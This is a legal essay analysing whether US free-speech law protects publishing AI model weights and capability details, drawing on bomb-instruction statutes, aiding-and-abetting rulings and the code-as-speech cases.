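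No jury considered these questions about *Hit Man*. The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in April 1998, as Southern Poverty Law Center's *Murder By the Book* reported. The following year, Paladin's insurer settled for several million dollars against the publisher's wishes, and Paladin stopped publishing the book. The Fourth Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. Judges elsewhere don't have to follow it.

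### Speech as part of another crime

Luttig's argument falls under a wider exception for speech integral to criminal conduct. A robber who says "hand over the money" can't claim a right to free speech, because the words are part of the robbery. The leading case is *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union of ice sellers had picketed a company to make it stop supplying non-union sellers, and the company would have violated a state law against restraints on trade if it had agreed. The Supreme Court held that the state could stop the picketing even though it involved speech.

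For years, the Court hardly used this exception. According to *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the Court did not cite *Giboney* from 1991 to 2005 but cited it six times from 2006 until the post was written. The exception now appears routinely in the Court's lists of unprotected speech, although its boundaries are still vague.

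Lawmakers cannot use the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct to justify any speech ban they like. Suppose Congress made it a crime to publish a method for drawing hacking skills out of a model. If publishing the method were enough to satisfy the exception, Congress could remove First Amendment protection from any speech by making it illegal. The exception makes sense only if the speech helps bring about a separate crime, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. A developer who advises a hacker on that break-in is part of the crime, but a researcher who publishes the same method for everyone has a much weaker connection to it, even if a hacker later reads the paper.

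### Section 842(p), element by element

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban, which the Senate passed that June. Her text, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, covered anyone who distributed information about making explosives and who "intends or knows" that the information will be used for a crime. It did not require the distributor to know who would commit the crime, so a publisher who was certain that one of a million readers would build a bomb could arguably have violated it.

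Congress dropped the proposal from the final bill and instead ordered the Attorney General to study the issue. In the resulting report, the Department of Justice (1997) found that detailed bomb instructions were easy to obtain from bookshops, reference works and the internet, and that criminals had probably used them. But it warned that the government can rarely punish people for spreading truthful, lawfully obtained information, even if it would be dangerous if used. It recommended that the law cover distributors who intend to facilitate crime and those who know that "a particular recipient" plans to use the information for crime. Congress enacted a version of the proposal along these lines in 1999.

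Both offences involve teaching, demonstrating or distributing information about how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction. They differ in what the government must prove about the distributor and the recipient.

| | Intent offence, § 842(p)(2)(A) | Known-recipient offence, § 842(p)(2)(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence | Knows that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime |
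| Recipient | Need not be identified | A particular person |
| Posting to the public | Covered if the publisher has the required intent | Doubtful unless the publisher knows of a particular reader's plan |
| Maximum prison sentence | 20 years | 20 years |

The ban on distribution "by any means" includes websites, which were the main concern in the congressional debates. The information need only relate "in whole or in part" to making or using a listed weapon. A written recipe plainly qualifies. It is less clear whether a weights file does, because it contains no readable recipe but may allow someone to produce one. A prosecutor could argue that this capability is enough, while a developer could answer that the statute would then cover a search engine.

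Section 842(p) also covers only certain weapons. "Weapon of mass destruction" includes chemical, biological and radiological weapons and many ordinary bombs, but not malicious software. A method for making a model write a computer virus therefore falls outside the section, although hacking laws may apply to someone who helps with an intrusion. This is a large gap for AI, since cyber abilities prompted much of the government's concern about new models in 2026.

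The planned activity must also be a federal crime of violence. That term used to include serious crimes that by their nature carried a substantial risk of force, but in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled that this part of the general definition was too vague to enforce. The planned crime must now have the use, attempted use or threatened use of force as one of its elements. Neither offence requires that an attack take place or that the instructions work.

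Prosecutors have used the law against online publication. The law professor Eugene Volokh notes in his 2005 article *Crime-Facilitating Speech* that a website operator named Austin signed an agreement in September 2002 to plead guilty to the intent offence in federal court in California. Austin had posted bomb-making information, and he received a year in prison. Because he pleaded guilty, no appeals court decided whether the First Amendment protected the page or what evidence would have proved his intent.

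Another defendant, Jarrett Smith, was a soldier in Kansas who sent explosives instructions to an undercover agent in online messages. He pleaded guilty in 2020 and was sentenced to 30 months in prison. The intent offence suits a sting like this because an undercover agent has no real plan to commit a crime, so the defendant cannot "know" of one.

Section 842(p) therefore already separates general publication from targeted help, but less simply than the proposed line for AI would. The known-recipient offence resembles coordinated assistance, but it requires no agreement or request from the recipient, so an unsolicited email to a known bomber is enough. The intent offence covers independent publication. It applies to someone who posts a recipe hoping that strangers will use it to kill people, even if he coordinated with nobody. A rule that protected all independent publication would therefore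 prohibit less than existing law does.

### Volokh's doubts about intent

Volokh thinks intent is a poor way to decide which publications the law may punish. A bomb manual, a newspaper that names a witness, a paper on software flaws, and a website explaining how to avoid a tax audit all help some people commit crimes while giving others information they can use lawfully. He calls such material crime-facilitating speech and argues that courts should judge these cases together, since a rule made for a murder manual could easily affect the newspaper.

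His first, practical objection is that jurors cannot observe a publisher's purpose directly, so they may guess at it from the publisher's politics. An anarchist who posts a chemistry lesson would be at greater risk of conviction than a university press that prints the same lesson. A purpose test would also miss much of the harm. After the *Hit Man* settlement, several people put the whole book online for free, many apparently to protest against censorship. Their copies were as useful to a murderer as Paladin's, but an intent requirement would protect the people who posted them.

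The same would probably happen with model weights, which others could repost for research, business or protest after a court punished the original developer.

Volokh proposes a First Amendment exception for speech that substantially facilitates crime in any of three situations. He is most confident about speech to a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use it for crime. He is less confident about widely published material with virtually no lawful uses, such as other people's passwords, and about material that could facilitate extraordinarily serious harms, such as nuclear or biological attacks. In the last two situations, he would let the government restrict publication to the general public, regardless of the publisher's intent.

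Volokh's argument is an important challenge to the proposed line. If he is right, the law should usually protect a publisher who acts independently, but not when the possible harm is a pandemic. He admits that this exception would sacrifice some valuable speech and might lead to broader restrictions. No Supreme Court decision has adopted his test. *Holder* concerned coordinated help for terrorist groups and did not approve a similar limit on independent speech.

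Open weights for a general-purpose model would not fit the exception for material with virtually no lawful uses. They might fit the exception for extraordinary harms if the government could prove that a particular model gave substantial help with a biological attack. A detailed weapon protocol would fit that exception more easily because a court could examine its instructions. Volokh set aside whether courts should treat computer code like other speech, and the same question arises for weights. He said his analysis would still apply to plain-language descriptions of what code does.

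He also argues that damages are poorly suited to regulating speech. A publisher that must pay for every misuse, but earns little from the public benefits of its information, will publish too little. Someone with no assets may ignore the threat of damages. An open-weight developer with substantial assets could face the same pressure to withhold useful models, while anonymous reposters would have much less to lose.

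### The limits of aiding and abetting

Federal law generally punishes a person who aids and abets a crime as if they had committed it. This rule could apply to weapons that section 842(p) leaves out, including computer viruses. But recent Supreme Court decisions make the rule difficult to use against someone who supplies a widely available product to the public.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They said the companies knew that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money but did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing. The companies had treated the group's members much like any other users, and failing to remove those members did not amount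 to participating in the attack.

The Court left open the possibility that a supplier could be liable for providing unusually dangerous goods to a terrorist group, and compared this to an earlier case about a company that kept mailing suspiciously large amounts of morphine to a doctor. A developer who gives a dangerous model to a known terrorist group could be in a similar position. A developer who posts the model for everyone has no such relationship with a particular user, although a plaintiff might argue that the model's danger makes up for this.

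The facts of *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) are closer to an open release of model weights. Mexico alleged that American gunmakers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers who armed drug cartels. The Court unanimously held that these allegations did not amount to aiding and abetting. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers helped with, and indifference to what dealers did was not enough. Mexico also objected that some guns were designed to appeal to cartel members, but the Court noted that the same designs appealed to law-abiding buyers. Similarly, most features that make an open model useful to criminals, such as the ability to retrain it, also attract law-abiding users.

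The Court went further in a copyright case, *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026. Sony and other copyright owners had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who illegally downloaded music. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) explains that seven justices joined an opinion limiting contributory liability to providers that induce infringement or supply a service tailored to it. Knowing that customers were infringing was not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but argued for keeping other forms of secondary liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a summary by an association of intellectual property lawyers. As a copyright decision, *Cox v. Sony* does not control a prosecution for helping a bomber,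 but it adds to a clear pattern of reluctance to hold general suppliers liable for what their customers do.

*Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* limited what counts as aiding and abetting under existing law, and *Cox* limited what counts as contributory infringement. None held that the First Amendment would prevent Congress from punishing a supplier who knowingly helped unidentified criminals.

*United States v. Hansen* (2023) comes closer to the constitutional question. Helaman Hansen had cheated hundreds of noncitizens by promising that adult adoption would make them citizens. Prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging or inducing people to live in the country illegally. He argued that the law was so broad that it covered ordinary speech, such as telling an undocumented grandmother to stay. The Court disagreed 7–2. It read the law as covering only purposeful solicitation and facilitation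 of specific acts known to be illegal, and concluded that the law therefore punished little protected speech. *Hansen* suggests that a law requiring purpose and a specific crime would be relatively safe from constitutional challenge, but it doesn't decide whether a law with less demanding requirements would be unconstitutional.

### What each mental state would mean for a publisher

A developer who posts a model because he wants strangers to build biological weapons has the purpose that the intent offence requires. His best argument might be that weights are not information "pertaining to" such weapons, but that argument would be weaker if he had retrained the model for that task or posted the necessary instructions with it. He could also cite *Hansen* to argue that a general wish for violence is not tied to a specific enough crime. The text of section 842(p) does not clearly require the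 publisher to choose a target or date, and because Austin pleaded guilty, his case did not test the point.

Purpose is not the same as motive. A getaway driver who knows about the robbery and chooses to take part is guilty even if he cares only about his fee. A developer who retrains a model for a client's planned bombing likewise risks conviction even if he does it only for the money. If he gives the client information about making the bomb, knowing about the plan is enough to meet the mental requirement of the known-recipient offence.

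It is harder to say whether a public release is a crime when the developer knows beforehand that one reader plans to misuse it. Suppose a stranger emails that he will use tomorrow's release to make a chemical weapon, and the developer believes him but publishes on schedule. A prosecutor could argue that the developer distributed the information to the stranger knowing what he intended. The developer would answer that the distribution was to the public, for reasons unrelated to the threat. Section 842(p) does not resolve this dispute. If publishing after such a warning were always a crime, anyone could obstruct a lawful publication by sending the publisher a credible threat.

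Most developers know only that some unidentified downloader will almost certainly misuse the model. That knowledge does not satisfy the known-recipient offence, and under *Smith & Wesson* it is a weak basis for aiding and abetting. The same applies to a researcher who publishes a usable method for producing dangerous material without wanting anyone to use it. The researcher's case is harder to defend if the document has few lawful uses, because a jury may infer that the researcher meant to help criminals.

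Congress could try to close this gap by making statistical knowledge sufficient, as Feinstein's first proposal arguably did. The constitutionality of such a law would be uncertain. If it applied to every release, it would also give developers a reason not to test their models, because a developer who found a danger would have the knowledge the crime requires, while one who avoided testing might not. Courts sometimes treat deliberate avoidance of an obvious fact as knowledge, but that would not cover a developer who never thought to check.

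A recklessness standard, which Section 842(p) does not use, would cover more of those developers because it does not require near certainty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed states to punish threats made recklessly, but explained that incitement requires a stronger mental state because it is so close to political dissent. Technical instructions are usually further from dissent than incitement, but more useful to innocent readers than threats. A recklessness law would also require a jury to decide whether a release was justified, weighing the help it gave criminals against its value to everyone else.

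## Are model weights speech?

No appellate court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights. The closest precedents concern computer code. Courts agree that code can be speech but disagree about when it is, because the same file can both inform a reader and control a machine. In the latest appellate decision, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause reviewed the older cases and found them more complicated than the slogan "code is speech" suggests.

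Lawyers distinguish coverage from protection. The First Amendment covers an activity if judges must apply a free speech test to a law that restricts it. It protects the activity only if the law fails that test. A court could therefore hold that weights are speech and still uphold a ban on publishing them.

### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to send it abroad. Three people challenged the rules in court, with different results.

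Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that printed the source code (the text programmers write and read) of several encryption programs. The State Department allowed him to export the book but not a disk containing the same code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal trial judge assumed that the code on the disk was speech but upheld the refusal under intermediate scrutiny. In his view, the government was worried about what people abroad could do with the disk, not about any idea it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back after the government reorganised the rules, so the decision has little value as precedent.

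Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share either the source code or an academic paper about it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the trial judge ruled for Bernstein on both. She even held that object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer makes from source code to run the program, was a protected language.

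The Ninth Circuit agreed with Bernstein in 1999, but on narrower grounds. Two of the three judges relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely, test hypotheses and review each other's work. They expressed no opinion on object code because they had no evidence about its expressive uses. The dissenting judge thought encryption source code was a tool for building a machine, even if professors sometimes shared it to show how the machine worked. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, but the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* therefore binds no court, although judges and software developers still cite it.

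The third challenger was Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. The judges thought the code's practical effects mattered only at the next stage, when a court decides whether the government may restrict it. They told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny but did not decide whether the export rules would survive.

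### What *Corley* added

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that First Amendment coverage may do little to protect a publisher. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked DVD copy protection. A federal statute prohibited distributing such programs. The Second Circuit held that both the source code and the object code were speech, since a programmer could learn something from either. But it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban, because the statute restricted the program's ability to instruct a computer to decrypt a film, regardless of what the code might teach a reader.

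A year earlier, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, the Second Circuit had considered a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers promised profits to people who followed the signals mechanically. The signals were in plain English, but the court refused to treat the system as speech because the sellers meant it to work "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". Under *Vartuli*, a program that produces words, as a language model does, is not always covered by the First Amendment.

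The courts in these cases distinguished what code tells people from what it makes machines do. A law that targets what code makes machines do usually faces intermediate scrutiny at most. But the courts never agreed on whether a publisher must first prove that somebody uses the code to communicate.

### The printable-gun ruling of 2026

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes computer files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give people in the state digital instructions that can program a printer to make a gun, unless they are licensed manufacturers. The company sued, together with the Second Amendment Foundation, whose members wanted to receive the files. (The company has also fought the federal government over export rules.)

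On 12 February 2026, a unanimous Third Circuit panel upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit. Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but that judges cannot assume it does, because code is by nature functional. The publisher must show that the particular use burdened by the law communicates ideas. A court considers the code's technical nature and purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code communicates.

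Defense Distributed had not supplied these facts. Its complaint listed file formats and claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but did not explain what most of the files contained or how anyone used them. Some were plain text files about gun laws, which the New Jersey statute doesn't restrict. The trial judge had invited the company to add detail, and it had refused. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether printable-gun files are speech.

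Krause also rejected the comparison with a musical score. Playing or composing music is always expressive, she wrote, whereas some code only carries out a task. She preferred a comparison with the technical charts that pilots use. Courts have treated these charts as products rather than speech, despite the information they contain, because pilots rely on them much as they rely on a compass.

Early commentators disagreed about who had gained from the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that it had improved technology companies' chances of getting First Amendment protection for their code. A Richmond law journal's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) described it as "A New Test and a New Obstacle". The second description is closer to the practical effect, because a publisher in the Third Circuit now has to prove that the First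 Amendment covers its code, while a publisher of source code in the Sixth Circuit can assume that it does.

Defense Distributed has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to remove that obstacle. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by its lawyers Blackman and Flores (2026), argues that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. Under *Junger*, it argues, function may help the government justify a restriction, but the government must still justify it. The petition also claims wide support from other appeals courts. Part of that support is thin, because in one of the cited cases, *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the government had conceded that the code was speech. But the Third Circuit's disagreement with *Junger* is real, and another court has already followed the Third Circuit. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal trial judge in Florida adopted its test in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*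 and denied temporary relief because the pleadings lacked the necessary facts.

The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the justices asked New Jersey in September to respond to the petition, after the state had declined to. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case. The petition also raises a dispute about whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey, so the justices could hear the case without deciding the question about code.

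One of the petition's arguments would help publishers of model weights. Blackman and Flores stress that gun files do not run themselves, because a user needs other software, a printer, materials and some judgement to make anything from them. A weights file also needs separate software to run. If the justices accept that such files are stores of information rather than working machines, AI developers will cite the decision.

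Under the Third Circuit's test, whether weights count as speech could depend on who publishes them and why. A company that posts a general-purpose model for customers to run would have trouble showing that the weights themselves communicate ideas. A researcher who publishes a small retrained model so that colleagues can check her claim about how models store facts would have a much better argument, because they would study the file as evidence. She would need to explain this in her complaint, which Defense Distributed failed to do.

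### The argument that weights are not speech

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote his article in reply to comments that the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Mozilla and others sent to the Commerce Department. They cited the source code cases and warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein thinks those cases support the opposite conclusion. He argues that courts protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, whereas people use weights to make a computer perform calculations.

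He asks readers to compare a few lines of source code for a toy model with the model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but not even an expert can read the weights, which look like a long list of decimals. People can learn what a model does only by running it or analysing it with other software.

Rozenshtein argues that weights aren't speech merely because publishing them may be the best way to tell others about the model. He uses an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised *Junger* when it was new. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it over and let someone take it apart, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Everything is informative about itself, so if that were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover every object and act.

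Rozenshtein developed the argument later in 2024 with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a reply to critics of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Their main addition was that no human authors the weights, since a training program sets them, and no human knows what output they will produce on most subjects. For conduct such as burning a flag or wearing an armband, the Supreme Court has asked whether the person intends to convey a particular message and whether viewers are likely to understand it. The three argue that weights fail both parts of this test.

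In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a Boston parade, the Supreme Court said that speech does not need a narrow message that someone could sum up, and gave Jackson Pollock's paintings as an example. The fact that people can't read weights isn't decisive either, since *Corley* covered object code, which few programmers would choose to read. Researchers can also study weights with software, much as astronomers use instruments to study data that mean nothing to the naked eye.

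The point about ordinary use survives these objections. Most people who download a model want to run it, and very few want to learn from the weights themselves. Rozenshtein concedes that there is no sharp line between speech and other things, but he thinks weights are clearly not speech. He allows for exceptions, such as a developer who publishes a model to protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would apply in that case, though the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest.

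### The argument that they are

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, gives the fullest reply in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He limits his claim to models trained on language. In his view, a model that has learned only the moves of the board game Go, or how proteins fold, would get whatever protection scientific data get.

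He first separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. Courts have usually allowed the government more freedom to restrict instructions. Because weights are data, he argues, decisions about decryption programs are the wrong precedents. Weights record the patterns in a huge body of human speech, and the people who made the record chose what went into it.

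Those choices matter because of *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The U.S. Supreme Court said that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's speech, even if it uses algorithms. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the selection of training data differently. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. He adds that the Chinese government audits models and their training data because it believes they convey ideas.

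He also argues that it does not matter that nobody can read the raw numbers, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, yet the music on it is speech. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a disc plays only the recording that the musicians chose to release, while a language model can answer questions that its makers never considered, including with answers that would appal them.

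The argument about editorial choice is weakest for the abilities that worry governments most. Developers often find out what a model can do in biology or hacking by testing it after training. A dangerous ability they did not choose is hard to call their message, and if they did choose it, they may be closer to the publisher of *Hit Man* than to a newspaper editor. A law aimed at a model's usefulness to a bomb-maker might not restrict the choices that Paradis describes, whereas a law aimed at its political slant would.

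Paradis also moves too quickly from claiming that weights are pure speech to concluding that strict scrutiny applies. Judges apply intermediate scrutiny even to laws that restrict books and concerts, if the reasons for the restriction are unrelated to content. He would still have to show that a rule about a model's size or abilities is really a rule about content.

Another argument rests on the public's right to receive information. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, lists Supreme Court decisions that recognise this right. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required Americans to return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, because a seller liable for the contents of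 every book would stock fewer, leaving the public with less to read.

Barthold is defending chatbot answers, and his argument is weaker when applied to weights. *Lamont* protected the right to receive the *Peking Review*, which was obviously speech. Someone who wants to download a Chinese model could cite that right, but a court would still have to decide whether the model's weights are speech. The Second Amendment Foundation's members wanted to receive the gun files, and the Third Circuit still required evidence that the files communicated something.

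Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all. He notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because players cannot read its object code. But he thinks most people do not need the weights, since they can use a model through its developer's website. That is a fair answer when the same model is available both ways, but it doesn't help someone whose preferred model exists only as a download, or who wants to ask questions that no company can record.

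### Is information always speech?

Those who argue that model weights are protected speech often cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted pharmacies from selling records of what each doctor prescribed, which drug companies used to plan sales visits. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law, writing that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". If that sentence is a rule, model weights could count as speech as easily as prescription records.

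Krause read the case much more narrowly. She pointed out that the Supreme Court went on to assume the prescription records were a mere commodity, but still struck down the law because Vermont was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. On that reading, the sentence about information was a passing remark. Her reading binds federal trial courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but a judge elsewhere could give the sentence more force.

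Even on her reading, *Sorrell* limits what a legislature can do. If Congress banned the weights of models that criticise the government, or of models from companies whose politics it opposed, a court could treat the weights as a commodity and still apply a demanding test, because the law's purpose would be to suppress a point of view. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree in their Lawfare article that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional.

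### When a program's function is to produce words

The distinction between expression and function worked well enough for encryption and DVDs. A court can describe how a decryption program unlocks a film, or how a gun file guides a printer, without mentioning speech. But a language model's main function is to produce text, so a law that restricts weights because of their function may restrict them because of the text they can produce.

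The case against protecting weights as speech is hardest to make when the dangerous capability is giving information. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that SB 1047 would have regulated weights for the dangerous capabilities they give users, not for anything they express. But if the capability is explaining how to make a virus more infectious, an official would have to read the model's explanations to decide whether it had that capability. The rule then looks content-based, at least for the model's answers.

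The argument for treating the danger as functional is stronger when the model acts without a human reader. Many current systems write and run computer commands on their own. If a model breaks into a hospital's network, the harm occurs without anyone reading its output, so the comparison with *Vartuli* is close. A model that designs proteins as strings of letters for a laboratory machine is similar. When a model teaches a person, the harm depends on what that person decides to do, as it does with a textbook. A court might therefore treat the same weights file as a machine in a case about hacking and as something more like a book in a case about instructions.

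### What courts have said about outputs

Whether a model's answers are speech is a separate legal question, but it influences the debate over weights. If the answers are not speech, the case for protecting the weights is much weaker. Even if the answers are speech, the weights might not be, just as a printing press is distinct from the pamphlets it prints.

The best-known decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal trial court in Florida in 2025. A teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and his mother sued the company behind it. The company asked for dismissal on First Amendment grounds, but the judge refused. According to the free speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech.

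Opponents and supporters of regulation have both overstated the importance of that sentence. The judge said that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, but she did not hold that outputs are unprotected. As *The Listener's First Amendment* notes, she tied her refusal to that early stage of the case. She treated the chatbot as a product for the purpose of the defective design claims and let them proceed. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, she also ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed these rulings.

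Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts *Garcia* with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested a chatbot's outputs could be expressive speech. Other chatbot lawsuits raise the same dispute. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a warning that if courts denied protection to outputs, a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders.

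That warning is persuasive, because it is hard to believe the First Amendment would allow an official to dictate a chatbot's account of an election. Barthold bases this conclusion on the reader's right to information and on the developer's choices about training data, goals and safeguards. CDT joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in a brief in *Garcia* that allows for both arguments. EFF's *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025) explains that outputs can reflect the choices of users as well as developers. A person who spends an hour instructing a model to write a satire has a stronger claim than one who asks it for a train timetable.

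Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that a chatbot's designers want it to produce almost any statement, including ones that neither they nor the user believes. For example, it can produce an answer about the best Beatle that everyone at the company may disagree with. They would treat models as tools for expression, which receive some protection but less than speech itself. Under this approach, a court could strike down political control of chatbots without treating a safety rule about weapons as censorship.

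### Written capability details

Publishing capability details in ordinary language is speech, whatever courts decide about weights. This includes publishing a test score, a paper on testing methods, or a recipe for a weapon, although the law can sometimes punish someone for publishing such a recipe. Even Rozenshtein's argument does not extend to academic research, and the trial judge in *Bernstein* readily treated the paper about Snuffle as speech. If a researcher publishes a chatbot's answers, her decision to publish them is expression even if the chatbot's own output is not.

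A law could therefore treat the two parts of one publication differently, as the State Department did with Karn's book and disk. If a researcher posted a paper about a dangerous ability along with the retrained model that shows it, a court might let the government block the model but not the paper. Treating the two differently can look silly when the printed version contains everything on the disk, but a paper about a model doesn't contain the billions of weights that a reader would have to type in.

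In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder for governments to avoid First Amendment limits by calling speech conduct. Colorado had prohibited licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy, which aims to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who used only conversation, challenged the law. Lower courts treated it as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. According to *The First Amendment in Therapy*, the justices reversed on 31 March, holding that the law, as applied to her conversations, restricted speech based on viewpoint. Only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. The Court did not decide whether the law survives, but sent the case back to the Tenth Circuit, which must apply strict scrutiny.

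An AI engineer who gives a client technical advice could cite *Chiles* against a law that classified all such advice as professional conduct. The decision is limited, though, because Colorado had taken a side in a dispute, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) emphasises. A ban on publishing ways to get help with weapons from a model would apply whether the writer admired or deplored the method. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* quotes a caution that a viewpoint-neutral law would "raise a different and more difficult question". The publishing ban would still be content-based, so it would normally face strict scrutiny unless an exception for crime applied.

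The reach of *Chiles* beyond therapy is uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicted that it would affect many disputes over medical regulation. But on 20 April, the Supreme Court declined to hear several cases about speech at work, to the disappointment of the Institute for Justice (2026), which represented people in them. Those refusals did not decide the merits of the cases. *Chiles* adds little to the debate over weights, because Chiles offered only talk therapy, whereas it is disputed whether weights are speech at all.

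### Which bans would survive

Whether weights count as speech would matter much more for a broad ban than for a narrow one. The table compares a ban on publishing the weights of every capable model with a ban limited to models that reliable tests show would greatly help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. Its predictions assume that the law applies to independent publication and that the government isn't targeting a viewpoint.

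| How a court classifies weights | Test | Ban on all capable open models | Ban limited to models with proven mass-casualty uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not speech | A rational link to a legitimate aim | Probably valid | Valid |
| Speech that also has a function, restricted for the function | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably invalid | Probably valid |
| Speech restricted for its content | Strict scrutiny | Almost certainly invalid | Uncertain |

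If weights are not speech, the government needs only a reasonable basis for a rule restricting their publication. Legislators could rely on a plausible prediction that open models will help attackers, even if many experts disagreed. The First Amendment would still apply if someone showed that the government was punishing a message, such as a developer's protest.

If a court finds any expression in weights, it will most likely apply intermediate scrutiny. Under *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the government must show that the harm is real rather than conjectural and that its rule will reduce that harm directly and materially. A ban on all capable models would probably fail, because it would stop the release of translation tools and coding assistants to prevent harm from a few models. A narrower ban could also fail if equally dangerous weights were already available from abroad, because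 it would then prevent very little harm.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein think that a law like SB 1047 would survive intermediate scrutiny. That test does not require the government to choose the least restrictive rule, and preventing mass deaths is more important than many interests that courts have accepted. They compare such a law to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison understates the burden on speech, because few outdoor fires are protests, while a language model's main function is to produce language. Salib and his coauthors accept that a law could still fail the test if regulators rejected safety certificates without reading them or set standards that no developer could meet.

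Strict scrutiny would require much more of the government. Protecting people from a pandemic or a nuclear attack is plainly a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about the evidence of harm and whether less restrictive measures would work. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to children because studies had found only a correlation between such games and aggression. A government that showed only that a model scored well on biology questions would face a similar objection. Challengers would also suggest less restrictive measures, such as having laboratories check who orders dangerous genetic material. The government would reply that those measures may fail and that nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

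Paradis points out that national security laws can survive strict scrutiny, and *Holder* supports him, although a court might demand more evidence before silencing a publisher who had no contact with a terrorist group. A narrow ban would be most likely to survive if independent testers had measured the uplift from the particular model and found that nothing comparable was already public.

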